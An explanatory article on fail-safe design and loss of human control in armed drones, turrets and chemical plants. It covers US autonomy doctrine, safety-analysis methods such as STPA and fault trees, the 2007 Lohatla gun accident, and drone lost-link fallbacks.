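# Fail-safe design and loss of human control in autonomous defence and industrial systems

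## What losing the controller means

Fail-safe design means deciding, before a machine enters service, what it will do when a part fails. In armed drones, gun turrets, power stations and chemical works, the most important part is often the controller, which issues the commands the system acts on. The controller can be a person, a computer, a learned model (software whose behaviour comes from training data rather than written rules) or a chain of these. Controllers can crash, stop sending commands or send contradictory ones. Loss of control means that no responsible person can direct or stop the system in time, which can happen even while every part of it still works. A system's fallback behaviour is what its designers built it to do once it detects that the controller is missing or unreliable.

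Suppose a sentry turret at an air base fence and a chemical reactor in a factory both lose their control computers. The turret can hold fire. Its motors stop, the gun stays where it was pointing, and passers-by are in no more danger than before, though people inside the base may be.

The reactor is harder to make safe, because a reaction that gives off heat continues whether or not a computer is running. An invented but ordinary batch might contain five tonnes of liquid, need 2 kilojoules to warm each kilogram by one degree, and give off 200 kilowatts. Without cooling, it warms by 200 ÷ (5,000 × 2) = 0.02 degrees a second, or 1.2 degrees a minute. At that rate, a safety margin of 50 degrees would last about 42 minutes, but reactions speed up as they warm. If the rate doubles with every 10 degrees, a common rule of thumb, the same margin lasts about 12 minutes (ignoring the ingredients that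 the reaction uses up). Nuclear fuel also continues to produce heat after the chain reaction has stopped, as it did at Fukushima in 2011.

In engineering, a safe state is a condition in which a system can stay without causing unacceptable harm. Switching off the turret puts it in a safe state, but the reactor reaches one only after something has cooled the batch or stopped the reaction.

### The control loop, and what can go missing from it

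Both machines use a control loop. A sensor takes a measurement, a controller compares it with a target, an actuator such as a valve or a motor acts on the comparison, and the process (the physical thing under control) responds. Then the sensor measures again. In the reactor, a thermometer reads 84 degrees against a target of 80, the computer opens the cooling valve slightly, and the temperature falls. In the turret, a camera detects a moving shape, the computer calculates where the gun should point, the motors turn it, and the next image shows how far off the aim still is.

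When the computer stops, the sensor, the actuator and the process remain, and what happens next depends on details that look minor on a drawing. If a spring opens the reactor's cooling valve whenever the signal is lost, coolant keeps flowing. If the valve instead stays in its last position, the reactor gets only as much cooling as it had at that moment, which may be very little.

Operators usually work outside the control loop, watching it on a screen and sending it new targets. If they lose the view, the screen goes dark or, worse, freezes on a plausible picture, though the loop itself may still be working normally. If they lose command, they can watch the temperature climb, or the turret swing towards a returning patrol, but nothing they press has any effect. Losing the protective functions is harder to notice. A separate system that shuts off the reactor's feed, or a metal stop that keeps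 the gun from turning towards the barracks, exists only to prevent a disaster. Such parts do nothing on a normal day, so nothing looks wrong when they break, and the plant may run for months in that condition.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, a June 2026 order on military and intelligence uses of AI, defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. Under this definition, losing either view or command means losing controllability. It is less clear whether the definition also covers the protective functions, since a weapon that its operators can see and steer would seem to meet it even if its last-resort stop did not work.

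### Fail-safe, fail-operational, fail-deadly

A fail-safe machine moves to its safe state when something in it breaks. The railway air brake is the usual example. A pipe running the length of the train holds air under pressure, which keeps the brakes off. If a hose splits or the train comes apart, the pressure drops, and a valve on each car lets air from the car's own tank push the brakes on, even if nobody has noticed the fault. A design is fail-safe only against particular failures, however. The tanks leak over time, so crews also set handbrakes on a parked train.

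Stopping is a safe response to failure for a train, because a stationary train is mostly harmless, but not for an airliner at 10,000 metres. Manufacturers therefore make airliners fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a failure, perhaps at reduced performance. A twin-engined airliner that loses one engine flies on to an airport at a lower altitude and speed.

A fail-deadly system attacks, or allows an attack, when it loses its controller. A hand grenade with the pin out is a simple example. The thrower's grip on the lever holds off the fuse, and the grenade explodes a few seconds after the thrower loses that grip for any reason. Like an air brake, the grenade relies on a steady force to hold something back, but losing that force leads to an explosion instead of applying the brakes.

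These labels should be applied to each function of a machine separately. In the reactor, the cooling has to be fail-operational, while the feed of fresh ingredients should stop. An armed drone that loses its operator may need its warhead to go inert but its engine to keep running, so that it does not fall on a village.

### Three jobs for a person

Designers give the human one of three jobs. A person may approve each action before the machine takes it, supervise the machine and step in to stop it, or set limits beforehand (such as an area, a time period or a kind of target) and leave the machine to act within them. Military writers tend to speak of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, though they use the phrases loosely.

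If the link between the operator and the machine breaks, a turret that needs approval for every shot stops firing. Doing nothing is tolerable in a turret but could be disastrous in a reactor with its cooling valve shut. A supervised turret is more dangerous when the link breaks, because a supervisor's silence ordinarily means "carry on" and a broken link is indistinguishable from silence. The turret keeps shooting with nobody able to stop it, unless its designers have added a rule that silence means stop. Limits set in advance still apply because they are stored on the machine, but they can't be adjusted if, for example, an ambulance arrives hours after an officer set them.

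Human supervision can fail even when the communication link works. The operator has to notice a problem, decide what to do, send the order and bring the machine to a halt before it does harm. A broken link prevents the order from arriving at all, but a slow link may also delay it too long to prevent the harm.

Most drones still need the link to their operators for nearly everything. In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Washington think tank CSIS count three to six people behind a single strike by one small piloted drone. They write that when jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link, most unmanned systems fall out of the sky or drift off course. Designers have responded by moving the human decision earlier. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine now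 carry software that takes control for the last 500 metres of the approach, so a jammer beside the target may no longer protect it. It is hard to tell how much further this has gone. The CSIS paper states that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on board a drone, but later states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

American doctrine points towards a shift from human approval to human supervision. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, describes a revised targeting manual that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. According to the manual, humans currently initiate actions, but in future systems AI will initiate them while humans monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The shift would still be a large change for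 designers of fallback behaviour, because an operator's silence, which now withholds approval, would instead allow the system to proceed.

### Always and never

Nuclear weapons show the underlying difficulty most clearly. Peter Feaver described the "always/never dilemma" in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), a statement to a US Senate committee. The weapons must always be usable when the proper authority orders it, since an enemy who thinks a surprise attack could disable them has a reason to launch one. They must also never go off by accident or without authority, since a single detonation might start a war that ends civilisation.

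Much of the engineering serves "never". US warheads carry sensors that block detonation unless the weapon has gone through the exact sequence of spin, gravity and altitude change expected in a real delivery. Later in the Cold War, weapons near likely battlefields had locks, called Permissive Action Links, that kept them inert without the right code. Robust communications serve "always". Pre-delegation, in which leaders give lower commanders the authority to fire before a crisis begins, is an extreme measure for the same purpose. It may defeat an enemy's plan to destroy the leadership first, but it also puts the weapon within reach of somebody confused or disobedient. Giles David Arceneaux of the University of Colorado argues that states which hand over the ability to fire early in a crisis endanger the stability between them.

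Locks carry the opposite risk, since each one could fail to open when needed. Feaver distinguishes a system that fails safe from one that fails "impotent", which leaves a country unable to respond to an attack.

Suppose each of two officers has a 1 in 100 chance of failing to act on a genuine order and a 1 in 100 chance of acting on a false one, and their mistakes are independent. If the weapon needs both officers, a false order gets through once in 10,000 times, but a genuine one fails about twice in 100. If either officer is enough, a false order gets through about twice in 100 times and a genuine one fails once in 10,000. With a third officer and a rule that any two must act, each kind of error happens about 3 times in 10,000, which is slightly worse than the lower figure but far better than the higher one. A better design can therefore reduce the trade-off between these errors, and Feaver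 credits earlier generations of leaders with improvements that did not make the dilemma worse. But the gain depends on independence, and most of it is lost if all three officers read the same faulty screen.

The more tightly superiors restrict their subordinates, the more reason the subordinates have to invent work-arounds, which the superiors may not know about. Feaver calls this the "paradox of control".

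A milder version of the same problem applies to turrets and reactors. A turret that holds fire at every glitch will not shoot a returning patrol, but it will not stop an incoming rocket either. A reactor shutdown that trips on the slightest odd reading will catch every runaway reaction but ruin many batches, and operators who have lost enough batches start looking for a way to bypass it. The US Department of Defense has ruled out making a weapon safe by having it never fire. Its directive on such weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), treats minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements (force against something that commanders and operators did not mean to attack) to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission. The White House memorandum also favours "always". It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or prevent its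 use, which rules out an off switch controlled by the supplier, even though such a switch might serve "never" quite well.

### How the United States defines an autonomous weapon

The same directive, number 3000.09, contains the American definitions. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The 2023 text defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further ...". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a type of autonomous system designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon has failed. A semi-autonomous weapon system is one intended, once activated, to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation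 of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not.

These definitions match the three human jobs poorly. They distinguish weapons whose targets a person selects from weapons that select their own, regardless of whether anyone can call the weapon back. A fire-and-forget missile homes in after launch without further guidance from its crew, yet it counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures maximise the likelihood that the seeker will find only the chosen target. Some semi-autonomous weapons cannot be stopped by anyone. A turret that picks its own targets counts as autonomous even if an operator can stop it at any time.

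The definition of "autonomous" depends on what a weapon can do, while the definition of "semi-autonomous" depends on what its users intend. A turret that can choose targets, but whose operators have standing orders never to let it, arguably fits both. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

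The label determines whether a weapon needs senior review. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The Department of Defense exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this review. It also exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed installation against sudden or massed attack, provided they fire at equipment and not people. The turret at the air base could therefore skip the review if it shot down drones under an operator's supervision, but not if it selected and fired on people climbing the fence.

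Bondar and Mande want the definition to also cover the software that fuses sensor data, assigns targets and directs many weapons at once. This makes sense for loss of control, because when one program commands a hundred drones, that program is the controller whose failure matters most. It may be running far from all of them.

The definitions may soon change. The White House ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, but no new version had appeared by the end of September 2026, the Russian-language outlet RTVI reported in *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* ("Death by a thousand cuts"), citing The Washington Post. A treaty is not about to settle the matter either. Mother Jones reported that talks among more than 120 countries in Geneva that November produced no binding rules and two more years of drafting.

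### The order of the design work

Designers work in sequence because each step depends on the one before. They first list the ways control can be lost. They then choose the fallback behaviour, which differs between weapons, where US rules on lost communications apply, and plants, where the choice depends mostly on physics. Only then can they design the detector for a missing or contradictory controller, because the certainty it requires depends on what a false alarm would trigger.

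Next, the designers build a shutdown function that works when somebody needs it. Any such function needs its own protection, because an enemy could also trigger it. For weapons, the designers also limit how long an abandoned one stays dangerous. For both weapons and industrial systems, they try to give people the time and the means to take over. If the controller is learned, they have to revisit several of these choices, because nobody can tell from its code how it will behave. Testing and deciding whether the result is acceptable come last, and quite often the team then has to return to earlier steps.

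## Listing the ways control can be lost

When an operator reports that a turret's controller is "offline", the word could describe six different conditions.

A silent controller has crashed or lost power and sends nothing. A frozen controller has stopped calculating, but its last command stays in force because the output circuit holds the last value. If that command was to fire, the turret keeps firing. A controller may also run normally but give wrong commands. If the reactor's thermometer slips out of the liquid and measures the cooler air above, the computer closes the cooling valve, which would be correct if the liquid were that cool.

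Two controllers can give conflicting orders. For example, the guard at the gate may order the turret to cease fire while the command post orders it to keep shooting. If the turret obeys whichever message arrives last, a few milliseconds of delay determine whether it keeps firing.

Sometimes the controller works and the operator knows what to order, but they are cut off from the system because jamming blocks the radio or a digger has cut the cable. In other cases, the organisation that gave the orders no longer exists. An air strike may have killed the base's commanders, or the company that ran the plant may have gone bankrupt and its staff left. The computer and the cable may still work, but nobody has the authority or the duty to answer.

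A turret stops receiving messages whether a computer has crashed, a radio has been jammed or the headquarters has been destroyed, but the right response depends on the cause. Waiting is sensible if the link may return in ten minutes, but if the headquarters no longer exists, the turret will wait until its power runs out.

### Working up from parts and down from disasters

A designer who works from memory will miss some of the ways control can be lost, so engineers use systematic methods. According to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015), industry has more than 100 of these methods, though analysts regularly use only a few.

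Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from a machine's parts. The analyst sets the scope, divides the machine into blocks and lists every way each block can fail, with the likely causes and the worst consequence. The analyst then scores each failure for severity, frequency and how hard it is to detect, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the scores into a "risk priority number". In the turret, a relay in the firing circuit might weld shut, so that the gun keeps firing after the computer has ordered it to stop. With invented scores of 10, 2 and 8, the relay gets 160. A camera that goes dark might get 4 × 6 × 1 = 24, so the engineers deal with the relay first. The number is crude, because a much less severe failure scoring 4 × 8 × 5 would also get 160.

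FMEA is good at finding single broken parts but poor at finding accidents in which nothing breaks. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a Navy pilot who, in a planned test, aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile instead, although no part had failed.

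A fault tree works downwards from a disaster. Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s to analyse the Minuteman missile. The analyst puts one unwanted event at the top, works out which combinations of events could cause it, joins them with AND and OR gates, and repeats this until only basic events remain. Finally, the analyst finds the minimal cut sets, the smallest groups of basic events that are enough to cause the disaster.

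Suppose the top event is that the turret's fire hits the barracks. The gun has to swing towards the barracks, because the computer gives a wrong bearing or the drive slips, AND the metal stop that should block the swing has to be missing. If each fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring during an exercise and the stop is missing 1 time in 100, the chance of the top event is about (0.001 + 0.001) × 0.01, or 2 in 100,000. There are two cut sets, each containing one fault and the missing stop. If the crew removes the stop for convenience, either fault is enough to cause the top event, and its chance rises a hundredfold.

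A fault tree covers only the disaster that somebody thought to put at the top, and the probability it gives depends on the estimates used to calculate it. Leveson and Thomas object that the calculation assumes failures are random, which is not true of software or people. A software mistake may recur every time the same conditions do. Even estimates for hardware can be badly wrong. Leveson and Thomas cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

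### STPA on a sentry turret

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) since 2004. It treats an accident as a failure of control, whether or not any part has broken. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a study of air taxis, cites earlier uses of the method on US ballistic missile defence and on the transfer of liquefied gas between ships.

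The analysis begins with the losses that the turret's owners want to avoid: deaths among people they did not mean to attack, and deaths or damage inside an undefended base. The analyst then lists the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. The turret might fire at the wrong people, fail to fire when the base is attacked, or fire outside its arc (the range of directions its commanders have assigned). Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, for example that the turret must never fire outside its arc.

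Next the analyst draws a diagram of who commands what. The base commander instructs the operator, the operator sends "permit fire" and "cease fire" to the turret's computer, and the computer drives the motors and the firing circuit. Camera images, the gun's bearing and the current permission travel back up this chain. Drawing the diagram is sometimes enough to reveal a flaw, such as two people who can send contradictory orders with nothing to settle the conflict.

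The analyst then considers four ways each command could be unsafe. A command might be missing, given wrongly, mistimed, or ended too early or too late. The last applies only to commands that stay in force for a while, as both of these do. Each entry must state the circumstances, because "permit fire" is dangerous only when the wrong people are in front of the gun.

| Unsafe command | Circumstances | Hazard | Design requirement |
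|---|---|---|---|
| "Permit fire" missing | An attack has begun and the operator has not responded | No defence | The alarm must reach the operator, then a deputy, in time for one of them to act |
| "Permit fire" given wrongly | A returning patrol is in the arc | Wrong target | The console must show friendly patrols and block permission while one is in the arc |
| "Permit fire" mistimed | It arrives late, after the attackers have left and medics have gone out | Wrong target | The turret must reject a permission older than a set number of seconds |
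| "Permit fire" ended too early or too late | It lapses during an attack, or outlasts one | Either | Permission must expire unless the operator renews it, with a warning beforehand |
| "Cease fire" missing | A patrol enters the arc while the gun is firing | Wrong target | The turret must stop by itself if it loses contact with the operator |
| "Cease fire" given wrongly | The operator mistakes attackers for a patrol | No defence | The operator must be able to reverse the order within a set number of seconds |
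| "Cease fire" mistimed | It overtakes the permission that it should cancel | Wrong target | The console must number its commands, and the turret must ignore any permission numbered before the latest "cease fire" |
| "Cease fire" ended too early or too late | It lapses when the computer restarts, or remains after the patrol is home | Either | Only a new permission may end it, and the console must show that it is in force |

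Some of these requirements raise the always/never dilemma. For example, if the turret stops whenever it loses contact, an enemy can disable the base's defence with a jammer. STPA reveals this conflict early, when changing the design is cheap, but the owners still have to decide which loss they would rather risk.

In the last step, the analyst looks for the causes of each unsafe command and finds most of the six conditions among them. A permission may stay in force because a computer has frozen or because the headquarters that could withdraw it has been destroyed. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) includes conflicting commands and missing communication between controllers in a diagram of causes to check. The analyst also has to explain how a correct command could have no effect. For instance, the operator might send "cease fire" in time, but the welded relay might keep the gun firing.

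### How the methods compare

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner tested the three methods with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart in 2014. Each of three groups of seven used every method once, on the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. On average, STPA produced 44% of the safety requirements the groups wrote down, FMEA 33% and fault trees 23%. STPA took an average of 116 minutes, compared with 94 for FMEA and 88 for fault trees.

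This is fairly weak evidence for STPA. The three shares add up to 100%, so they measure how much each method contributed to the pooled list, and nobody knows how many real dangers were missing from every list. The experiment produced only nine group reports, from people with little experience of safety analysis. On the other hand, sessions lasted two hours, so the STPA groups may not have had time to finish.

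Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also summarise a case study in which Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with ARP 4761, the aerospace industry's recommended process, on an aircraft's wheel brakes. STPA identified hazards that the standard process had omitted, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations. Leveson and Thomas make the much broader claim that in every evaluation STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and more, at much lower cost. As the method's inventors, they may be biased in its favour, and the Stuttgart timings don't support the claim about cost, at least for beginners.

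STPA also has trouble with learned controllers. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compared it with an extended version, DeepSTPA, which also covers how developers build the learned component. Standard STPA identified only some of the hazards, but DeepSTPA was more complex and took longer.

An engineer used to fault trees could object that STPA gives no probabilities, so its table lists freak events alongside weekly ones. Leveson and Thomas reply that each row traces back to a loss, and the owners can rank the losses. That helps with severity, but a team with money for one improvement still won't know which fault is likelier. The engineer could also object that some rows are pointless because a safeguard, such as a second stop button, already exists. Leveson and Thomas answer that STPA is deliberately a worst-case method and the safeguard may fail too, which seems right for a turret.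 They also call the four ways a command can be unsafe "provably complete". Even if that is true, the analyst may not have listed every command.

### The Lohatla accident

On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at the Lohatla training centre in South Africa. The gun was a twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon Mk V, a Swiss design that can aim under computer control.

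The defence minister described the accident to parliament four days later (Lekota, 2007, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*). Eight guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, firing at ground targets up to two kilometres away. It was the battery's first day with live ammunition. The crews had set the guns to manual, which meant sighting each gun on its target and clamping the barrel in position. In electric mode the barrels move, but only within boundaries preset in the computer. The gun on the far right stopped firing, and technicians repaired it while the others continued. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung completely to the left and fired a burst along the row.

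Accounts differ on how long the burst lasted. According to Lekota's statement, one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second, while the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) quotes him as saying one-eighth of a second. Each barrel fires about 550 rounds a minute, so 15 to 20 rounds should take about two seconds, which is still too short for anyone to intervene.

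The first press reports blamed the computer. Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007), in *9 killed in army horror*, described a gun that spun through full circles and sprayed hundreds of shells while an officer tried to shut it down. Their description does not match the official account. Richard Young, who ran a defence electronics company, gave ITWeb a more serious argument for a software fault. He had worked on upgrades to South Africa's air defence artillery in the 1990s and said he had seen a gun go out of control several times in trials. He had also heard that Oerlikon, which took no part in the upgrade because of the arms embargo, had warned against fully automatic control of this model. Jim O'Halloran, an editor at the defence publisher Jane's, suggested a mechanical cause instead, in which a jammed shell went off, ignited other ammunition and set the turret spinning (Engadget, *Software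 glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says*, 2007).

The military inquiry also found a mechanical cause, though a different one. Semono (2008) reported in *Lekota: Lohatla deaths were an accident* that the inquiry blamed a broken connection between the gearbox that turns the gun and a selector lever, apparently the one for choosing between hand and motor drive. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Engelbrecht (2008) reported in *Software acquitted* that the police likewise ruled out software and negligence.

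The mechanical explanation is better supported, since the pins are physical evidence and the crews had set the guns to manual. But outsiders could not check the inquiry's reasoning. A ministry spokesman called full publication unlikely in Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008), and the report was still secret under a later minister, according to Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*. Whether the fault was mechanical or in the software, the end stops should have kept the gun within its arc and cut its power, but Young told Engelbrecht that they had apparently not been in place.

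### Would the analysis have found it?

None of the eight rows in the turret table describes the Lohatla accident. The order to fire was correct, and the crew had no time to withdraw it. The table covers commands to fire, but the accident arose from where the gun was pointing. No row leads to the third hazard, firing outside the arc. The analyst should have noticed that gap and added the commands that aim the gun and hold it still.

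A full STPA would probably have found the problem, though this is easy to say in hindsight. Clamping the barrel was in effect a command to hold the gun still, but the gun moved anyway. The last step of STPA includes looking for reasons why a correct command might have no effect, and a broken connection in the turning gear is an obvious one. Comparing the two firing modes would also have shown that the computer enforced the arc only in electric mode. In manual mode, safety depended on the clamp and any end stops the crew had fitted.

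FMEA might have identified the pin sooner, since it is a single part with an obvious way to fail, but the analyst would have struggled to score how often it would fail without knowing about the failure abroad. Test firing gave little warning either. If the ten pins had already sheared, eight guns picked at random from the 48 would include at least one of them about 87% of the time. But another battery had fired 500 to 800 rounds from each of the eight guns two days earlier without an accident. Leveson's textbook, *Engineering a Safer World*, has a section on controls that degrade over time. An analyst applying it here would have asked how the army would learn that a pin was failing. The army depended on inspections and on a manufacturer that did not pass on what it knew.

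A fault tree with "gun fires along the row" as its top event would have shown most clearly why the end stops mattered. A sheared pin can cause the accident only in combination with a second failure when the stops are fitted. If they are missing and the clamp could not hold the gun once the connection had broken, the sheared pin is a cut set by itself.

All of these analyses could have missed the layout of the range. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control diagram does not usually show physical distances. A diagram of one gun would not show seven other crews standing in a line to its left, where a single burst could hit them all. The analyst would also have needed a plan of the firing line.

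## Choosing what a weapon does when control is lost

Once designers have listed the possible failures, they choose a fallback behaviour for each one. A weapon that has lost its controller can hold fire, return to base, loiter (wait near a set point), stop, scuttle itself (sink or crash on purpose), finish an attack on a target that a person chose, or search for new targets. Most designs use several of these in sequence. An armed drone might hold fire as soon as the link drops, circle for a while in case the link comes back, then fly home, or crash itself in an uninhabited area if it doesn't have enough fuel to get there.

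The timing of such a sequence is easy to get wrong. Suppose a drone is 150 kilometres from base with two hours of fuel, flies at 120 kilometres an hour and should land with 15 minutes of fuel left. The flight home takes 75 minutes, so the drone can circle for 30. A headwind of 30 kilometres an hour lengthens the flight to 100 minutes, and the drone can then circle for only five. If it were programmed to circle for 20 minutes regardless of wind, it would land with 25 minutes of fuel in still air but reach the runway with empty tanks in that headwind.

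### Holding fire

For a turret, holding fire is the natural choice, and it is easy to undo because the gun can fire again as soon as the link returns. Until then there is a gap in the base's defence, and how much that matters depends on what the turret is for. If it guards a fence against people on foot, a soldier can usually reach the gun within a few minutes. If it shoots down rockets, nobody will reach it in time, because a rocket fired from five kilometres away at an average of 300 metres a second arrives in about 17 seconds. Two turrets on the same base could therefore sensibly have different fallbacks.

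Holding fire is not enough to make a machine safe when it is already moving. A loitering munition, for example, is a small drone that circles until it has a target, then dives on it and explodes. It can break off the dive, but it still has to come down somewhere with its explosive on board, so some munitions destroy or disarm themselves.

Little is public about what fielded gun turrets do when they lose their control link. The best known are South Korea's SGR-A1, a border gun developed by a Samsung company, and Israel's Sentry Tech guns along the Gaza fence. Public descriptions cover the sensors, the range and whether a person has to approve each shot, though accounts of the SGR-A1 disagree on the last point. Descriptions of what either gun does when somebody cuts its cable are very hard to find. Armies have a good reason for secrecy, since an enemy who knew the fallback could exploit it.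 Outsiders can only infer that a gun that needs approval for every shot stops firing when it loses its link.

### Returning and loitering

Large drones usually carry a stored route to follow if the command link fails. The crew loads it before take-off and updates it as the mission progresses. Returning to base takes an armed machine away from people it might hurt, saves an expensive aircraft and gives air traffic controllers a path they can predict. But the route may be out of date and lead through airspace that has closed since take-off. It may also depend on satellite navigation, which an enemy jamming the command link is probably jamming too. A drone that flies straight back also shows the enemy where its base is.

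An uncrewed aircraft that loses its control link may fail to turn back as programmed. On 2 August 2010, a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout helicopter lost its link a little over an hour into a test flight in southern Maryland. It should have returned by itself, but it flew about 37 kilometres towards Washington and entered the restricted airspace around the capital. After about half an hour, operators regained control through a different ground station and brought it back. The Navy blamed a software fault. Lost-link routines run so rarely that a fault in one can stay hidden for years and first appear when nobody can correct the aircraft from the ground.

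A year earlier, the US Air Force had used a cruder remedy, firing on its own drone. On 13 September 2009, a crew lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, during a combat mission over Afghanistan. The drone stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country, towards Tajikistan, so the Air Force sent a crewed fighter to shoot it down over a remote part of the north. According to later accounts, the missile wrecked the engine, and the operators regained the link in time to steer the falling drone into a mountainside.

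The fighter served as a last-resort stop function, separate from the drone's own electronics. That independence is valuable, but this method depends on a fighter within reach, few stray drones and empty ground below, so it would not help much against fifty small drones over a town.

Loitering suits short interruptions because the drone stays where its crew expects it and can resume the mission if the link comes back. But a circling drone is an easy target, and if it circles within a jammer's range, it may stay cut off until it runs out of fuel. It is better to program the drone to return to the last place where the link worked. If several drones share a waiting point, each needs its own altitude.

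### Stopping, and why boats are different

Unlike a turret, which stays in place when it stops, a boat drifts after stopping its engine. In a current of one knot (1.85 kilometres an hour), it would travel about 17 kilometres in nine hours, and it can end up in a shipping lane, on rocks or in an enemy's hands. It is also an obstacle for anything behind it, and a boat following 200 metres behind at 35 knots has about 11 seconds to notice and turn.

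US Navy tests off California in 2025 ran into several of these problems. Reuters reported in August that a drone boat had stalled during a test in July and another had then struck its side, ridden up over its deck and dropped back into the water. A few weeks before that collision, a support boat was towing a different drone boat when it suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water, but rescuers got him out and he declined medical treatment. People familiar with the incidents blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and another supplier's autonomy software. That explanation comes from unnamed sources, not from a published inquiry, so it may well be incomplete.

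The towing accident shows that "stop" is not enough as a design requirement. A stopped engine under software control can start again whenever the software sends the command, and the crew of the support boat needed an engine that could not start. A switch that physically cuts the fuel or the ignition during a tow would have protected them whatever the software did.

In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported on another trial off California, held that May. More than a dozen boats had rejected their instructions and idled as a precaution, and crews spent the night towing them in. The stalled boat in the later collision had failed, but these boats apparently did what their designers intended. Their fail-safe still left them drifting as a hazard to other vessels and made sailors do dangerous work in the dark.

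A better design could have a boat that stops at sea run its engine slowly to hold position or keep its bow into the waves, while showing lights and broadcasting its position. The boats around it need a matching rule, such as slowing and spreading out when a nearby boat stops communicating. All of this requires power, navigation and a working computer, so a boat whose computer has failed needs a simpler last resort, perhaps an anchor in shallow water.

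Scuttling deals with both drift and capture. In December 2011, Iran displayed an American RQ-170 stealth drone, apparently almost intact. Iran said it had taken control of the drone electronically, while American officials blamed a malfunction. Either way, Iran would have had less to study if the drone had wrecked itself. But scuttling is irreversible. A false alarm that makes a turret hold fire for a minute does little harm, while one that triggers scuttling would sink a boat worth millions, along with its fuel and possibly its explosives. Scuttling makes sense only after other fallbacks have run out, or when capture is close.

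### One failure, a whole fleet

Military communications can fail without enemy jamming. On 24 July 2025, Starlink, the satellite internet network run by SpaceX, failed around the world for about two and a half hours. Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX vice-president, attributed the outage to a failure of internal software that runs the core of the network. Ukrainian forces relied heavily on Starlink for communications and drone video, and Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, said it had gone down along the entire front.

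Designers tend to consider lost links one machine at a time. Suppose that each of 20 drones has a 2% chance of losing its link during a mission. If the failures are independent, the commander will lose contact with one drone every two or three missions on average, and almost never with more than two or three in the same mission. If the links fail only when a shared satellite network fails, the average number of lost links is the same, but the commander loses all 20 drones' links together, about once in 50 missions.

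Fallbacks that work for one drone can get in each other's way when many drones use them at once. If 20 drones return together and each landing takes three minutes, the last has to wait 57 minutes for the runway, and few will have enough fuel for that. Twenty boats that each stop safely become a field of obstacles. It helps to give each machine a different waiting time, altitude or landing place, and to add a second link that shares nothing with the first. A radio that uses another frequency but the same satellite company would not have helped on 24 July.

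### Finishing an attack that a person began

The remaining two fallbacks allow the weapon to keep attacking. The milder one lets it finish an attack on a target a person has already chosen.

Ukraine makes wide use of small attack drones that can continue towards a target after the pilot loses the video link. The pilot flies the drone by video and marks a target, such as a vehicle or gun position, when it appears on the screen. Software on the drone stores the target's appearance, finds the same shape in each new frame and steers to keep it centred. If the pilot's picture freezes because of jamming or a hill blocking the signal, the drone carries on. This software is already common on both sides of the war and takes over for roughly the last 500 metres.

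In a March 2025 CSIS study, Kateryna Bondar reported that guidance of this kind raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, an army would need one or two drones per hit instead of about seven. The figures come from reports by people working with the drones, not from a controlled trial. They measure whether a drone reached its target, but not how often the lock slipped to something else.

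The risk of finishing an attack after control is lost depends mainly on how long ago a person decided to attack. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. In that time nobody can call it off, and a person on foot can walk about 27 metres, far enough to come within range of the explosion. But the pilot saw the scene just before losing control, so it has probably not changed much.

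Tan describes a case where the decision is much older. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for the individual tanks. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank can travel 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so it could be anywhere within more than 300 square kilometres. The drones would still be pursuing a target that a person chose, but in practice they would have to search that area to find it.

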